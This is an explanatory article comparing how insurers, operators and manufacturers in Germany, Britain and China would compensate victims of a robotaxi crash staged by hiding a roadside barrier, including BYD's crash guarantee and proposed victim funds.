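The first two dates come from Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker, in *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* and *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. The third comes from Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*.

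The wider tampering offence would be a better fit for a hacker than for the barrier attacker, who never touches the taxi. Prosecutors would more likely charge the barrier attacker under an older law against endangering road users, which covers interference with roadside barriers.

The permit scheme lets taxi services start before the rest of the Act applies, but a permit alone doesn't put a taxi on the 2018 Act's list. The passenger's lawyer should first check whether the taxi was listed. If it wasn't, the passenger would have to prove that the operator was negligent before its insurer had to pay.

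### Britain's product law may follow the EU's

The insurer's case against the manufacturer would normally come under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the EU's old directive and doesn't clearly cover standalone software. The new Directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, but Northern Ireland must adopt it under its post-Brexit arrangements, as the law firm Eversheds Sutherland explains in *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). The 2018 Act covers Great Britain but not Northern Ireland, according to the legal scholar Goudkamp. Once Northern Ireland has adopted the Directive, a passenger in Belfast will have a stronger claim against the manufacturer than one in London, but no automatic claim against the insurer.

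In October 2026, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed bringing software and AI into British product law while keeping the defence for undiscoverable defects. According to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026), the Commission also proposed an unusual rule for cases where a defect is exceptionally hard to prove. The manufacturer could either accept the alleged defect and pay damages, starting at 50% and adjustable up or down, or take on the burden of proving there was no defect.

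For a £100,000 claim, accepting would cost the manufacturer about £50,000. If fighting would cost £20,000 in legal fees, it would be cheaper on average only if the chance of losing were below 30%, because a 30% chance of paying £100,000 adds an expected £30,000. Many doubtful claims would therefore end with the manufacturer paying about half. The proposals are open for comment until January 14, 2027, according to the Law Commission's *Product liability* page, and the government doesn't have to adopt them.

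*UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government has also promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for such breaches. That could affect manufacturers whose cars can be hacked, but a law about insecure technology might not cover attacks that use mirrors or cloth to fool a car's sensors.

### China starts with the taxi company

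China's compulsory motor insurance doesn't cover people inside the insured vehicle, so it would pay the passenger nothing. She has a better claim under the Civil Code, which makes a carrier liable for injuries to its passengers during the trip. The carrier avoids liability only if the passenger's own health caused the injury, or if it proves that she acted deliberately or with gross negligence. The taxi company would therefore have to pay her even if a stranger's crime caused the crash, the car had no defect, and a careful human driver could not have seen the barrier.

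The driver behind is outside the taxi, so the taxi's compulsory insurer pays her first under Article 76 of China's Road Traffic Safety Law (2021 version). Since 2020, the limits have been 18,000 yuan for medical costs and 180,000 yuan for death or disability if the insured vehicle bears some responsibility, and a tenth of that if it bears none. If the police blamed only the attacker, she might get 1,800 yuan towards her medical bills from the taxi's insurer and have to seek the rest from the attacker, who can't be found.

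China's national traffic law assumes a human driver, so some cities have made their own rules for cars without one. Under Shenzhen's 2022 rules, when a fully autonomous car with no driver is responsible for a crash, its owner or manager pays. They can then recover the money from the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the harm.

Chinese law makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and, like EU law, gives them a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. It is less clear that the manufacturer must also pay the attacker's share of the damages. The Civil Code allows a court to divide a loss between people whose separate acts combined to cause it. A manufacturer could use this to argue that it owes less, an argument that Article 13 of the EU Directive would rule out.

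### What has BYD promised?

Manufacturers may take on some of the cost by contract. On May 28, 2026, the Chinese carmaker BYD (2026) promised to cover losses from crashes in China involving its assisted-driving system for cities. The system requires a driver to watch the road, so the promise doesn't apply to driverless taxis.

BYD's statement, which Smy quotes in *BYD to accept liability for accidents caused by its self-driving system*, covers a "legally liable accident" while someone is using the system "in compliance with regulations". A "legally liable accident" is one in which the BYD driver is at fault, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson in *BYD takes on crash liability for God's Eye*. BYD pays for injuries, repairs to the driver's car and damage to other people's property. The cover is a guarantee that comes with the system rather than an insurance policy, and it lasts a year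 with no upper limit.

The wording of BYD's guarantee is poorly suited to attacks. Suppose a BYD car hits the hidden barrier. If the cover was impossible to see, the driver may not be at fault, so the crash may not count as a "legally liable accident" and the guarantee may not apply. If the cover was plainly visible, the driver is probably at fault, but BYD could argue that someone who missed it wasn't supervising the system properly. The guarantee is most useful between these two cases, when a driver was using the system correctly but still bears some legal blame.

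The quoted statement has no exception for sabotage by a stranger. TechRepublic's *BYD Offers Crash Cost Coverage for God’s Eye Assisted Driving* (2026) reports that the guarantee has conditions and limits, so an owner would need to check the contract. Even so, BYD has agreed to pay for some crashes without proof of a defect, which is more than product liability law requires.

### The barrier crash under each system

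The table assumes that the police never find the attacker.

| | Who pays the passenger first? | Who pays in the end? | What does the accomplice get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Germany** | The operator's motor insurer, unless the attack counts as force majeure | The manufacturer if the insurer proves a defect, otherwise the insurer | Nothing if his role is known; otherwise a reduced payment, because he hit the car ahead |
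| **Britain, taxi on the official list** | The taxi's insurer | The manufacturer if the insurer sues and proves a defect or negligence, otherwise the insurer | Nothing if his role is known; otherwise a payment reduced for his careless driving |
| **Britain, taxi not on the list** | The operator's insurer if she proves negligence, or the manufacturer if she proves a defect | Whoever was negligent or made the defective product; if nobody, she bears the loss | Nothing if his role is known; otherwise he must prove negligence or a defect too |
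| **China, in Shenzhen** | The taxi company | The manufacturer if the company proves a defect, though perhaps only a share; otherwise the company or its insurer | Nothing if his role is known; otherwise perhaps a small payment from compulsory insurance |

The British rule that helps the passenger most also helps an undetected accomplice. He must show that the taxi helped cause the pile-up in which he says he was hurt, but not that the taxi was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can protect itself by investigating before it pays. If it shows that he lied about something fundamental, an English court must normally dismiss his whole injury claim, including any genuine part.

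### When the attacker has no money or hits a whole fleet

Britain and the EU countries have funds that compensate victims of uninsured or untraced drivers. These would pay if the attacker used a car, for example by cutting in front of the taxi, braking and driving away, but they wouldn't normally pay if he used a cloth, because no uninsured vehicle caused the harm. China's road accident fund mainly advances the cost of emergency treatment and funerals.

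EU countries must also run schemes to compensate victims of violent intentional crime, but covering a barrier to stage an insurance claim may not count as violence. The passenger would rarely need either kind of fund as long as the taxi's insurer or operator pays. She would need one if the taxi was uninsured, or if an attack was so large that it bankrupted the companies responsible.

National law can't cap what a manufacturer owes victims under the EU Directive, but victims may still get nothing if nobody is liable or the liable companies are insolvent. The Directive therefore lets countries set up schemes to compensate them, and says these should preferably not use public money. Germany's parliament has asked the government to examine a privately funded scheme, A&O Shearman reports, though the request isn't binding.

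Each contributor's share of a private fund would depend on how many contributed. Suppose one attack on a shared weakness injured 2,000 people, with average losses of €100,000. Collecting the €200 million over ten years would take €20 million a year. That is €1,000 a year per vehicle if the operators of 20,000 robotaxis contributed, or 50 cents per vehicle if 40 million motorists did.

The wider charge would be easier to collect, but ordinary drivers would then be paying for a weakness that only the manufacturers can fix. A fund could avoid much of that burden by paying victims first and then recovering the money from any manufacturer whose product proved defective. If the manufacturer was already bankrupt, the fund's contributors would bear the loss.
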